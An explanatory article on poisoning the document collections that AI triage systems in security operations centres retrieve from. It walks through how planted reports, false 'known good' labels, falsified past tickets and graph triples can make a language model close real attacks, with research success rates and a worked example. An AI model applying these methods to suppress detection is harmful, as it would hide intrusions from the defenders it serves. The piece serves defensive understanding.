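# Poisoned documents in security retrieval systems: how they can hide attacks, and how to guard against it

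## What does a security team's retrieval system do, and who can write to its documents?

Security teams have begun to use language models that look up threat reports, old cases and internal notes before judging whether a warning points to a real attack. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document collection, the corpus, for each question and the model answers from them. Corpus poisoning is the deliberate adding or altering of documents in the corpus so that the model gives the answer an attacker wants. If a passage wrongly describes an attacker's server as a harmless service, for example, the model may judge the attack harmless too. This can lead to detection suppression, in which the system closes a real attack or vulnerability, ranks it low or excludes it from alerting, so that no analyst acts on it.

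### One alert's way through a security team

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the SOC's work into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the resulting alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. Triage means deciding which alerts need attention, and in what order.

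Suppose a laptop in the accounts department contacts a web domain that no machine in the company has contacted before. Software on the laptop records the connection. A SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from the whole organisation and compares them with detection rules, raises an alert. An analyst opens the alert and wants to know which program made the connection and whether anyone has seen the domain before. The domain may be an indicator of compromise, an observable sign of an attack such as a suspicious address or the hash (digital fingerprint) of a malicious file. So she searches old tickets and the team's threat intelligence (information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure), and reads the company's own notes. Then she passes the alert on for investigation or closes it.

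An analyst can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alarm about harmless activity, and a false negative is a real attack that passes as harmless. The terms are easy to confuse because analysts and programs also label an alert "false positive" when they close it. If that label is wrong, the result is a false negative.

Most alarms are false, and checking them takes time. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025) reports Microsoft's claim that 90 percent of the emails employees report as phishing are harmless, and that an analyst may need up to 30 minutes to establish this for one email. At that rate, the harmless emails among a thousand reports would take up to 450 hours to check. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey from Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work, puts the average for security investigations in general at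 about 75 minutes. Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that respondents to the yearly SOC survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, most often named a lack of skilled people as their main operational challenge.

Software that closes harmless alerts by itself can save a security team time. Microsoft says one hospital network saves nearly 200 hours a month this way. But the software can also close the wrong alert. In *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026), Dropzone AI, which sells this kind of product, says its worst failure is an investigation that finds a real threat benign.

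### The same alert through a retrieval system

A RAG system prepares its documents long before any alert arrives. *LLM-powered threat intelligence* (Alhuzali, 2025) describes a complete example called RAGIntel, which answers questions about attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' groups, tools and techniques. The software first splits each document into chunks of 2,000 characters, then splits those into chunks of 500, with some overlap so that a sentence on the border keeps its context. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors in an index with the original text.

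When a question comes in, say whether the domain in the laptop's alert belongs to a known attacker, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector as well. The system can now compare it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The formula doesn't include the passage's truth, author or age, so a designer who wants those to count has to add them separately.

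The system copies the k passages with the highest scores (the "top k") into the prompt, which is the text the model reads, along with the question and some instructions. One such system, RAGIntel, also runs a keyword search, because exact names and numbers often matter in this field, and merges the two lists. It then takes ten passages, reorders them with a ranking model and keeps the best three, so a single passage makes up a third of what the model reads from the corpus.

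This kind of retrieval puts a passage into the prompt because it resembles the question, but a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. Alhuzali tested RAGIntel on 50 threat reports with the attackers' names removed and asked it to name the attackers. The system scored 0.091 for context precision, which measures, from 0 to 1, how relevant the fetched passages are and how high the relevant ones rank. For one report about an Iranian group, it fetched passages that listed the authors, titles and dates of older reports and contained almost nothing about what any group does. The language models in the test are now old, but they only wrote the answers and didn't choose the passages. The task itself was partly responsible for the poor results, because the same group goes by several names and different groups behave alike.

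Commercial products add more steps. In Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the documentation of an agent in the company's security platform, the path of one alert looks roughly like this:

1. The agent waits, by default five minutes, for related events to arrive.
2. It makes a first assessment from the alert's own details. If it rates the alert as low risk, the investigation ends there.
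3. Otherwise it looks up the file hashes, addresses and domains in Google Threat Intelligence and in VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on files and websites. It checks when the organisation first saw them, and reads the tags and priority of the case to which the alert belongs.
4. It reconstructs which program started which, decides what is still missing and searches again.
5. It gives a verdict, true or false positive, with a level of confidence and an explanation.

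Google says the average investigation takes 60 seconds. Much of the retrieval is done by querying databases directly, without comparing vectors. Direct queries and vector search carry a similar risk of poisoning, because in both the model bases its verdict on material that somebody else wrote.

### Three uses, with different consequences

RAGIntel answers threat-intelligence questions, which is the least risky of the three jobs that security teams give retrieval systems. An analyst asks which group uses a certain technique, reads the answer and decides what to do. A wrong answer can mislead her, but the system doesn't close any alerts itself.

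Alert triage gives the system more power. Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent that runs whenever a supported alert appears. If the agent judges the alert to be a false alarm, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the threat to be real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Analysts therefore see the dismissed alerts only if they go back and look. Every verdict comes with an explanation that an analyst can read.

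The third job is vulnerability triage, which means deciding which vulnerabilities to repair first. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, and organisations learn of far more of them than they can repair at once. SC Media, in an article that promotes Google's products, cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which found that the median time to fully resolve a known vulnerability was 43 days. Organisations in the study had fully repaired only 26 percent of the critical vulnerabilities on the list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In *Enhancing CTI Awareness of Small and Medium Enterprises with LLMs*, Panebianco, Amigoni and colleagues describe a system that helps small firms with triage. It compares the public register of vulnerabilities, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), with a list of the software and versions that a firm runs, adds information from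 threat reports, and explains in plain language what to do. If the system wrongly treats a flaw as unimportant, there is no alarm to reveal the mistake, because no attack has happened yet.

### Who can write to the corpus

Alhuzali uses ATT&CK, which is about as safe as a public corpus can be because specialists curate it. Alhuzali assumes that its records are accurate and complete, but notes that curation reduces the risk of poisoning without removing it. A corpus that has to cover this week's attacks cannot be so selective. Panebianco and colleagues used crawlers to collect 49,747 documents from 15 public sources, in addition to the CVE records. They intend the crawlers for reputable sources, but they list blog posts and hacking forums among the places where information about attacks appears. Their software extracts names and relations only from words that occur in a report, which keeps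 it from inventing facts but doesn't filter out false statements in the report.

An organisation can also connect its own documents to Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security work. Microsoft's *Describe knowledge base connections* lists wikis, investigation and response procedures, historical data and material from public repositories as possible sources. According to *Microsoft Security Copilot*, a guide by the consultancy Bridewell, ordinary users with the "Contributor" role can upload files, as well as administrators. However, Microsoft describes Copilot as consulting uploaded files when a prompt mentions them, which limits how many answers they can affect.

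Elastic, another maker of security software, separates the two cases more explicitly. In Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base*, a user needs a special privilege to edit entries that affect other people's answers. Elastic explains that an administrator can also connect a whole index, such as one of threat reports or vulnerability scans, and the assistant will then automatically draw on new items added to it. The privilege restricts who can connect the index, but after that, anyone who can add to the index can influence the answers. Elastic also describes how to bring in messages from a Slack channel about ongoing incidents. The company now directs customers to a successor, Agent Builder, which does not use the old entries, though customers can give its agents similar context by other means.

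Past verdicts can also serve as evidence. Inspira Enterprise, a security firm, offers a triage agent that checks how analysts closed similar past incidents. Microsoft's triage agent can store an analyst's correction as a "lesson" and use it as supporting evidence when a similar email arrives. The feature works only for email alerts, and the analyst must explicitly choose to teach the agent. The software also checks whether the lesson is relevant and whether it contradicts earlier ones.

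The table shows common arrangements. The rows on public sources describe how such sources generally work. The speeds are orders of magnitude, and they depend on how often a team imports its feeds, which could be every few minutes or once a week.

| Document type | Who can write to it | Who checks it | How fast it enters the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor threat reports | Researchers at security firms; inside the team, whoever uploads the file | The firm's editors; the uploader, who may only skim it | Minutes after upload |
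| Open threat feeds | Depends on the feed: its operator, selected partners or any registered user | The operator, with anything from manual review to a simple format check | Minutes to hours, usually with no person involved |
| Advisories and CVE records | Software makers, public agencies and bodies authorised to issue CVE numbers; outsiders can report flaws to them | The issuing body, which may not have reproduced the flaw | Hours to a day, at the next import |
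| Exploit repositories | On open code-hosting sites, anyone with an account; curated archives take submissions from the public | On open sites, often nobody; in curated archives, the editors | At the next crawl |
| Blogs and forums | Their authors and members | Moderators, if any; the team, when it picks its sources | At the next crawl |
| Runbooks (written response procedures) and wikis | Employees and contractors with editing rights | The document's owner, where there is one | Minutes to a day, at the next indexing |
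| Closed tickets and stored lessons | Analysts, and increasingly triage software | A supervisor, for a sample at best; some products check lessons automatically | On closing or saving |
| Logs | The organisation's machines, though outsiders choose part of the content, such as email subjects and file names | Usually nobody | Seconds to minutes |

The logs in the last row are easy to overlook as a place where outsiders can write. A mail server's log contains whatever subject line the sender typed, so an attacker can add text to it without an account on any system. Closed tickets can also preserve mistakes. If a triage agent wrongly closes an alert and a later agent looks up how the team handled similar cases, the later agent retrieves the mistake as precedent.

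Elastic's *Add a threat intelligence PDF as custom knowledge for the AI Assistant* (2024) says users can turn a vendor's report into usable knowledge in less than five minutes. That speed helps during an incident, but five minutes is much too short for anyone to check the report's claims.

### How far teams have gone by late 2026

AI in some form is now normal in SOCs, but it is harder to say how much of it retrieves documents or is allowed to make decisions. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, 79 percent use AI or machine-learning tools, 36 percent as part of a defined workflow and 43 percent without one. "AI or machine learning" also covers older statistical detection, so the share using RAG is at most 79 percent and probably well below it. The most common approach, at 38 percent, is to use a vendor's product as supplied, which leaves the choice of what it retrieves largely to the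 vendor. Another SANS survey, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (2026), found that 78 percent of organisations use AI in their security strategy, up from 50 percent a year earlier, and that 63 percent report significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45 percent.

Estimates of adoption vary widely for agents that investigate alerts on their own. According to Dropzone AI, the analyst firm Gartner puts stand-alone "AI SOC agents" at 1 to 5 percent of their market and assistants inside existing products at 20 to 50 percent. In Prophet Security's survey, 40 percent of respondents had deployed AI in the SOC and 56 percent were evaluating or piloting it. In an earlier Gartner survey, quoted in MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025), 42 percent were piloting or using AI agents for threat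 detection and response. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. Gartner's lowest figure covers only products that work across many vendors' tools, the 42 percent figure includes pilots, and companies that sell such agents have no reason to define them narrowly. Gartner warns buyers about "agent washing", the habit of calling any AI feature an agent.

The products can already do a good deal without an analyst. Microsoft's agent resolves false alarms itself. This feature is generally available for emails that users report and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. Google lets customers choose whether alerts close automatically. An example in its *Agentic Automation* sends a false-positive verdict with high confidence straight to an automatic "Close Alert" step and one with lower confidence to an analyst. CrowdStrike advertises "bounded autonomy" for its triage product,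 meaning that customers define when automated actions occur.

How teams use these settings is less well documented, and much of the evidence comes from vendors. An executive of the vendor Exaforce writes, in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, that most teams begin with recommendations that an analyst approves, and let the software do more on its own as its record on common alerts improves. Vince Stoffer of the network-security firm Corelight says, in Help Net Security's *Bringing AI into the SOC means watching for shadow AI*, that a human must still step in before an agent blocks or responds to anything. His caution concerns actions that could interrupt the business. Vendors may automate the closing of alerts so readily because it does not cause such interruptions.

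A representative of a commercial SOC in Russia told the magazine Xakep that the team lets AI work autonomously on simple or high-volume tasks, with a person verifying the result, and that it still plans to build vector databases and RAG. Crowley's survey has no figure for how many alerts software now closes without an analyst. TechInformed observed that Google had published the number of alerts its triage agent handled and the time it claimed the agent saved, but no false-positive rates or detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval.

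## How can a planted document make malicious activity look benign?

A planted document can make an attack look harmless only if the system retrieves the document and the model relies on the false claim in it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that started research on this attack, calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

### Why both conditions matter

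Zou and colleagues compared texts that met both conditions with texts that met only one, using general-knowledge questions and a wrong answer chosen in advance for each. Texts that closely resembled the question without containing a false answer filled the retrieval results, but the model gave the chosen wrong answer to only 3 percent of the questions. Texts designed to force the wrong answer, without regard to retrieval, almost never reached the prompt and succeeded for 2 percent of the questions. Texts that met both conditions succeeded for 97 percent.

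The retrieval condition depends on rank. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, who study poisoned threat intelligence, describe it with a formula. In slightly simplified notation, D is the set of genuine documents, P the set of planted ones, q the question and C the context, meaning the passages that the system copies into the prompt:

C = the k passages d in D ∪ P with the highest sim(q, d)

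Here sim is the similarity score, usually the cosine from the previous section. In their model the attack succeeds when the context contains at least a threshold number M of planted passages:

|C ∩ P| ≥ M

The left side is the number of planted passages in the context. Dividing this by the total number of passages retrieved into the context gives the poison inclusion rate.

Neither formula includes the size of the corpus. A planted passage competes only with passages that resemble the same question, so millions of documents on other subjects don't make it less likely to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question among 2.7 million and reached the 97 percent above. Among 21 million Wikipedia passages, the figure for the same questions was 95 percent.

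The threshold M is a simplification. When Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five in the prompt, one passage succeeded for 48 percent of the questions, two for 76 percent, three for 84 percent, four for 90 percent and five for all of them. Each extra passage raised the success rate, and there was no threshold at which the attack suddenly began to work. A team therefore can't assume that a majority of genuine passages makes it safe.

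The generation condition needs its own measure, the poison adoption rate, which is the share of trials in which the system's decision depends on a claim found only in the poisoned document. A high inclusion rate with a low adoption rate would mean that the system retrieves the poisoned document but the model rarely uses its claims.

### A worked example

Suppose the laptop in the accounts department has contacted cedar-ledger.example, a made-up domain where an attacker sends stolen files. The triage system searches its corpus for information about the domain and takes the five best passages. The attacker has planted two reports that describe the domain as part of a legitimate billing service. The table shows what enters the prompt in three situations.

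| Place in the prompt | Known domain, clean corpus | Known domain, two planted reports | New domain, two planted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genuine, 0.82 | Planted, 0.86 | Planted, 0.86 |
| 2 | Genuine, 0.80 | Planted, 0.84 | Planted, 0.84 |
| 3 | Genuine, 0.77 | Genuine, 0.82 | Genuine, 0.82 |
| 4 | Genuine, 0.74 | Genuine, 0.80 | Empty |
| 5 | Genuine, 0.71 | Genuine, 0.77 | Empty |
| Poison inclusion rate | 0 of 5, or 0% | 2 of 5, or 40% | 2 of 3, or 67% |

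With the known domain, the planted reports push out the genuine passages that scored 0.74 and 0.71. Genuine passages still outnumber planted ones three to two, but the scores measure resemblance to the question, so the most useful evidence may have ranked last. For example, the passage at 0.71 might have come from a long malware analysis that mentioned the domain once, in a list of the attacker's servers. If the three remaining genuine passages give only the registration date and the hosting company, the planted reports are the only passages in the prompt that address whether the domain is dangerous.

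The new domain is worse for the defender because only one genuine passage about it exists, so the planted reports are the majority without displacing any genuine ones. The table assumes that the system discards passages below a minimum score and leaves the last two places empty. A system with no minimum would fill them with passages about other domains. The inclusion rate would then be 40 percent again, but two of the three passages about this domain would still be false.

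Jia and colleagues warn that emerging threats favour the attacker for this reason. In their small test on threat groups, one query out of five retrieved only poisoned passages. The model's own knowledge is also of little use here. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models reject some false evidence because it conflicts with what they learned in training, but training won't have taught them anything about a newly registered domain.

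### Four false claims that lead to suppression

The planted reports in the example contain a false "known good" label. Such a label might mark a domain as belonging to a billing service, or a file hash as belonging to an ordinary software update. Teams keep genuine labels of this kind so they don't have to investigate the same harmless update every week. A false label affects every alert that includes the domain or hash, though other signs, such as the program that made the connection, may still reveal the attack. The rest of the document can be accurate. Jia and colleagues found that their method sometimes linked planted documents to clean ones, largely because the planted ones also contained correct facts.

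A planted document can also make a threat seem low priority, which leaves the alert or vulnerability open but lowers its place in the team's queue. The document might describe an attacker's tool as a nuisance that only shows advertisements, or exaggerate how hard a flaw is to exploit. Because the team works from the top of the queue, an item near the bottom may wait for weeks. A review of closed alerts won't find the mistake, since the item is still open.

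The damage can last longest when a document recommends an alert exclusion. Detection rules often need exceptions for legitimate software that repeatedly triggers them, and runbooks and vendors' notes list such exceptions. If an analyst or an agent follows a false recommendation and excludes a folder, a program or a domain, the SIEM stops raising alerts about it, so none reach the triage system. Deleting the planted document doesn't remove the exclusion, which is now a setting in the SIEM.

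The attacker can also falsify a past case, using a ticket that records that the team investigated a similar alert and found it harmless. A system that Jia and colleagues cite matches new incidents with historical ones, much as Inspira Enterprise's agent does. The false case can influence an alert about a domain it doesn't mention if the two alerts look alike, so it can still help the attacker after they change domains.

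Jia and colleagues argue that when an agent searches several times, a poisoned passage found early can steer the later searches. In the cedar-ledger.example case, the agent might look up the billing service instead of the program that sent the files. In the one measurement from Zou and colleagues, the attack succeeded less often against a searching agent than against plain RAG. It worked for 72, 58 and 52 percent of the questions in three question sets, compared with 97, 99 and 91 percent for plain RAG. Perhaps the extra searches brought in more genuine evidence, but the agent was simple and answered general-knowledge questions, so the result is weak evidence about an agent in a SOC.

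### How a wrong verdict becomes evidence

A corrupted past case doesn't require access to the ticketing system. The triage system can write the false record itself, if it saves its verdicts and later retrieves them:

1. The system retrieves the planted reports and closes the alert about cedar-ledger.example as a false positive.
2. It saves a ticket whose explanation repeats the claim about the billing service.
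3. The next indexing run adds the closed ticket to the corpus.
4. The laptop contacts the domain again, and the SIEM raises a new alert.
5. The system retrieves the old ticket along with the planted reports, closes the new alert and saves another ticket.

After three rounds with the new domain, the corpus contains two planted reports, three false tickets and the one genuine passage, which scores 0.82. The tickets describe the same kind of alert about the same domain, so they may well resemble the question more closely than the genuine passage does. If all three score above 0.82, the system retrieves five false passages, only two of which the attacker wrote, and leaves out the genuine one.

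These tickets are hard to recognise as a problem because nothing is wrong with their provenance, the record of who wrote a document, where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. The company's own software wrote the tickets during real investigations, and nobody has tampered with them since. If the team finds and deletes the planted reports, the tickets remain and still support the same verdict.

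The closest evidence comes from attacks on agents' memory, the notes that an agent stores for later tasks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three such attacks, in which planted records influence what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. These attacks support the second half of the loop, where a stored falsehood affects a later decision. Whether the whole loop can run in a particular SOC depends on how the product stores its verdicts. Microsoft's lesson feature needs an analyst to complete the loop, but a system that indexes every closed ticket can complete it without one.

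### Prompt injection and poisoned training data

Planting a false statement in the corpus as evidence, such as a claim that a machine belongs to an approved testing team, is corpus poisoning. People often confuse it with prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that acts as an instruction, such as an order to close all alerts from that machine. A retriever can deliver both, sometimes in the same document.

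The difference matters because a filter that looks for commands won't find any in a plain false statement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a language model to screen texts for attacks. On one set of questions, it caught 95 percent of the prompt injections but only 10 percent of the texts that made false claims. Telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved passages also made almost no difference against the false claims, as one would expect, since they contain no instructions.

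Poisoning training data changes a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Zou and colleagues point out that this is difficult when a team uses a model from a large company, because the attacker would have to compromise the company's training. Corpus poisoning leaves the model unchanged and can take effect as soon as the system indexes the document. It is also easier to reverse, at least in principle, because deleting the document ends its direct influence, while a poisoned model may need retraining or replacement. However, the saved tickets and SIEM exclusions described above can remain after the document is deleted.

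### From five planted texts to one

*PoisonedRAG* reports a 90 percent success rate with five planted texts per question in a corpus of millions. Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three public sets on eight language models, all now old. Their system retrieved five passages per question, as many as the attacker had planted, and on one question set 96 percent of the retrieved passages were planted. The models therefore had almost nothing genuine to read when the attack reached 90 percent. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted.

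Zhang and colleagues object that an attacker can't usually outnumber the genuine passages, because planting many texts is costly and easier to notice. They examined 50 questions in a clean system and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. They use this to show how heavily five planted texts would dominate the prompt, but it also means that three planted texts would be enough for a majority on most questions.

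The CorruptRAG attack uses one planted text per question and is meant to work by claiming that the other evidence is out of date. Tested on four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it succeeded for 84 to 98 percent of the questions, depending on the attack variant, the model and the question set. The basic version of PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text, succeeded for 52 to 83 percent. Raising the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30 hardly reduced CorruptRAG's success, so one planted text making this kind of claim can be enough (M = 1), even among 29 other passages.

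False updates are a particular concern for security teams because their documents contain so many genuine ones. For instance, when a company recovers a hijacked domain, a threat feed correctly changes its verdict from malicious to harmless. A model that ignored all such corrections would misjudge cases like this, so the team can't simply tell it to distrust updates.

Other one-document attacks followed. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports success across six models on questions that require several steps of reasoning, including when the planted claim contradicted the model's own knowledge. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false answer as the result of a change in established knowledge. This attack succeeded on 61 to 91 percent of the questions, but the test conditions favoured it. The models were small, and two of the three corpora contained 200 genuine passages or fewer,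 so the planted documents had little competition for a place in the prompt. The result is therefore better evidence for the generation condition than for the retrieval condition.

### False facts in a knowledge graph

Some systems retrieve from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as (Stuxnet, uses, DLL injection). Stuxnet is malware, and DLL injection is a way of running code inside another program. In GraphRAG, a language model extracts the triples from ordinary documents, so an attacker can still attack the system by planting text.

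Building a knowledge graph from the documents gives some protection. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on about 300 cyber-security questions. The attack succeeded for 97.4 percent of them on plain RAG, and for 68.4 and 63.2 percent on two graph-based systems. The paper gives two reasons. The model that extracts the graph's triples may leave out a planted claim, or correct it when genuine text is nearby. Retrieval also favours entities with many connections, and a newly planted entity has few. *KEPo* (2026) also found that the success of ordinary poisoning can fall by up to 80 percent on such systems, but concluded that they are still not robust.

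A graph is vulnerable because many answers can depend on one triple. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the answers to how to detect Stuxnet and how to mitigate it both rely on the fact that it uses DLL injection, so both go wrong if the graph contains a different technique. Their attack on such shared facts succeeded for up to 98 percent of the questions and needed less planted text than attacking each question separately. In a security team's graph, a false link between a domain and a trusted supplier could similarly affect every alert that involves the domain.

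An attacker who can edit existing text may need to change very little of it. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes an attack on chosen answers that succeeded more than 93 percent of the time. A second attack in the paper targeted the whole graph and cut the share of correct answers from 95 to 50 percent by altering less than 0.05 percent of the corpus.

Zhao and colleagues studied graphs that an attacker can edit directly, as anyone can edit the public database Wikidata. They added at most 20 false triples per question, compared with an average of about 4,200 triples in the relevant part of the graph. The systems retrieved at least one false triple for more than 90 percent of the questions. On the harder of two question sets, however, one system used the false answers in only about half of the cases where it retrieved them, or roughly 45 percent of all questions (0.9 × 0.5). That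 system's partial protection came almost entirely from its model rather than its retriever.

### What the attacker needs to know

The attacks differ in the access they assume. None of those in the table lets the attacker change the model or delete genuine documents.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | What the attacker knows | What the attacker cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Five texts per question | The question; in a stronger version, also the retriever's parameters | The corpus and the model |
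| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | One text per question | The question and its correct answer | The corpus, the retriever's parameters and the model |
| ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues | One document per question | The question | The retriever's and the model's parameters |
| Attack on shared facts, Liang and colleagues | Text from which the system builds a graph | The target questions | The corpus, the graph, the retriever and the model |
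| Attack on an editable graph, Zhao and colleagues | Up to 20 triples per question | The question and the whole graph | The retriever, the model and the correct answers |

All five assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. An attacker can predict much of what a SOC's system will look up without seeing its searches, because the question comes from an alert that the attacker's own actions cause, and the attacker chooses details such as the domain and file names. The attack can often succeed even if the attacker doesn't predict the exact wording. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions, the success rate of their basic attack fell only from 97 to 87 percent on one question set and from 91 to 79 percent on another.

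To use CorruptRAG, an attacker must also know the correct answer, which Zhang and colleagues assume they can get by asking the system beforehand. An intruder doesn't need to ask, because they already know that their own server is malicious. But they may not know whether the team's corpus includes any source they can write to. The experiments assume that access, and Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether an attacker would have it in a real system.

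## How does poisoning differ from ordinary hallucination?

A hallucination is a statement that neither the model's sources nor the facts support, and that nobody caused on purpose. A poisoned answer is also false, but the model may be repeating its sources accurately. In the cedar-ledger.example case, two retrieved reports describe the domain as part of a billing service, and the model repeats their claim.

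The answer is therefore grounded. Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support an answer, whether or not those passages are true. A simple way to score it is to split the answer into separate claims and count them:

groundedness = claims that the retrieved passages support / all claims in the answer

Suppose the system answers that the domain belongs to a billing service, is three weeks old and is hosted by a certain company. The planted reports support the first claim and a genuine passage supports the other two, so the answer scores 3/3. Another model might correctly answer that the domain belongs to an attacker and give the same age and host, but it would score 2/3 because no passage supports its first claim. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on evaluating applications built on language models, describes how an answer can be grounded but wrong,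 or correct but ungrounded. A triage model can therefore close an alert about a real attack without inventing any evidence.

### Four causes of the same wrong verdict

A wrong "harmless" verdict can also come from an outdated or mistaken document, or from a correct document that the model misreads. The table compares the four causes.

| | Hallucination | Poisoned document | Outdated or mistaken document | Correct document, misread |
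|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model adds a claim that no passage supports | Someone plants or alters a document on purpose | The author made an error, or the facts changed later | The model applies a true statement to the wrong thing |
| Direction of error | Either way | The way the attacker wants | Either way | Either way |
| Repeatability | Often varies between runs, but some errors recur | High while the passage stays in the prompt | Also high | Can vary with the model and the wording |
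| Who is affected | Users of the same model, with any corpus | Users whose systems retrieve the document, even with different models | The same | Users who ask about something close to the document's subject |
| How long it lasts | Until the model, the prompt or the evidence changes | Until the team removes the document and whatever it led to | Until someone corrects the document | Until the model or the prompt improves |
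| Remedy | Better evidence, a better model, or permission to answer "unknown" | Removal, a block on the route it came by, and a review of past verdicts | Correction or an expiry date | A check that the passage answers the exact question |

The direction of error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a system handles 10,000 alerts and hallucinates on 1 percent of them. Some of those 100 mistakes turn harmless activity into alarms, and an attacker can't choose which alerts are affected. A planted document might change the verdicts on only three alerts, but those could be all the alerts an intrusion caused. The system's overall accuracy would fall by 0.03 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

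Repeatability is a less reliable clue. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions in different prompt formats. Models changed their answers to more than half of the questions in a medical set, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. On a set built around common misconceptions, they tended to give the same wrong answer each time. An answer that changes from run to run is therefore probably not caused by a strong poisoned passage, but a stable wrong answer could come from either poisoning or a persistent hallucination.

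A persistent hallucination recurs at every company that uses the model, while an error caused by poisoning recurs where the poisoned document is retrieved. So if a second model gives the same wrong verdict from the same passages, and the first model gives a different verdict from another corpus, the documents are the more likely cause.

### Errors that nobody planted

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* that errors in threat-intelligence work come mainly from the evidence, because reports about attacks are fragmented, contradict one another and change quickly. They tested general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and models specialised in security on tasks ranging from explaining an indicator to recommending a repair. They sorted the failures into 15 types, with models proposing labels and people checking doubtful cases.

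People labeled 22 percent of cases as involving conflicting reports and 14 percent as involving contradictions between old and new evidence, though one case can involve several types. These figures show that bad evidence is common, but they are weaker support for the word "mainly". The most frequent type, at 23 percent, was an attack pattern unlike anything in the model's training, which is a limit of the model as much as of the documents. None of the 15 types covers plain invention, so the study didn't measure how often the models made something up.

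The paper's cases show how closely an innocent error can resemble poisoning. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, some advisories described the patches as a complete fix. Others warned that web shells, hidden pages through which an attacker controls a server, could survive patching. The first group of advisories led a system to conclude, with unwarranted confidence, that patching was enough, which is what an attacker would have wanted. In another case, a model attributed the 2023 attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit to a group called Silence because of a tool mentioned in early reports, although later evidence pointed only to the group Cl0p.

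A model can also misread accurate documents, in which case there may be no false document in the corpus to find. Microsoft's monthly bulletins list many vulnerabilities together. When a threat report mentioned attacks on one of them, GPT-5 concluded that attackers had used all the others in the same campaign, though both documents were correct. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found a related failure in search agents, which answered the question asked with true evidence about a similar but different question. In vulnerability triage, an agent could clear version 4.1 of a program because a report correctly describes version 4.2 as safe. Prompting the agent to check the question's exact conditions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

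A fix for accidental errors can help an attacker. Meng and colleagues found that changes to retrieval, including a preference for recent and corroborated sources, cut contradictions between old and new evidence from 17.5 to 4.3 percent for general-purpose models. But an attacker can plant the newest document in the corpus and a second one that corroborates it. They also note that the same flaws can enter a collection of threat data on purpose or by accident.

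### Why the usual checks let poison through

Citations are the most visible protection against hallucination. If the model must name a source for each claim, an analyst can see when the source doesn't exist or covers something else. A planted report passes this check because it exists and contains the claim. Citation scores can also miss planted reports. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which tests a small research agent, counts a claim as supported if the cited source backs it, and warns that an agent can score well while citing the wrong sources. Even when a source is poisoned, the citation shows the analyst which document to investigate.

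Groundedness scores automatically compare an answer with the retrieved passages. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that judges whether one text follows from another, comparing each answer with each retrieved passage. They asked the same 50 questions twice, first with a clean corpus and then with a partly poisoned one, in which about 15 questions had a poisoned source document. On its own, this check flagged none of the poisoned cases. Some of the poisoned documents may never have reached the prompt, so the check wasn't necessarily tested on all 15. But it measures only whether the passages support the answer, so an answer that faithfully repeats a poisoned passage should pass.

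The score also depended on how a model phrased its answers, and cautious openings lowered it even when the answer was correct. In Giri and colleagues' full system, which gives this score the most weight, one model's wordy and hedged style led to false alarms on 21 to 23 of 85 clean cases. A team that tunes its system for high groundedness could therefore favour a model that flatly repeats a planted claim over one that expresses doubt.

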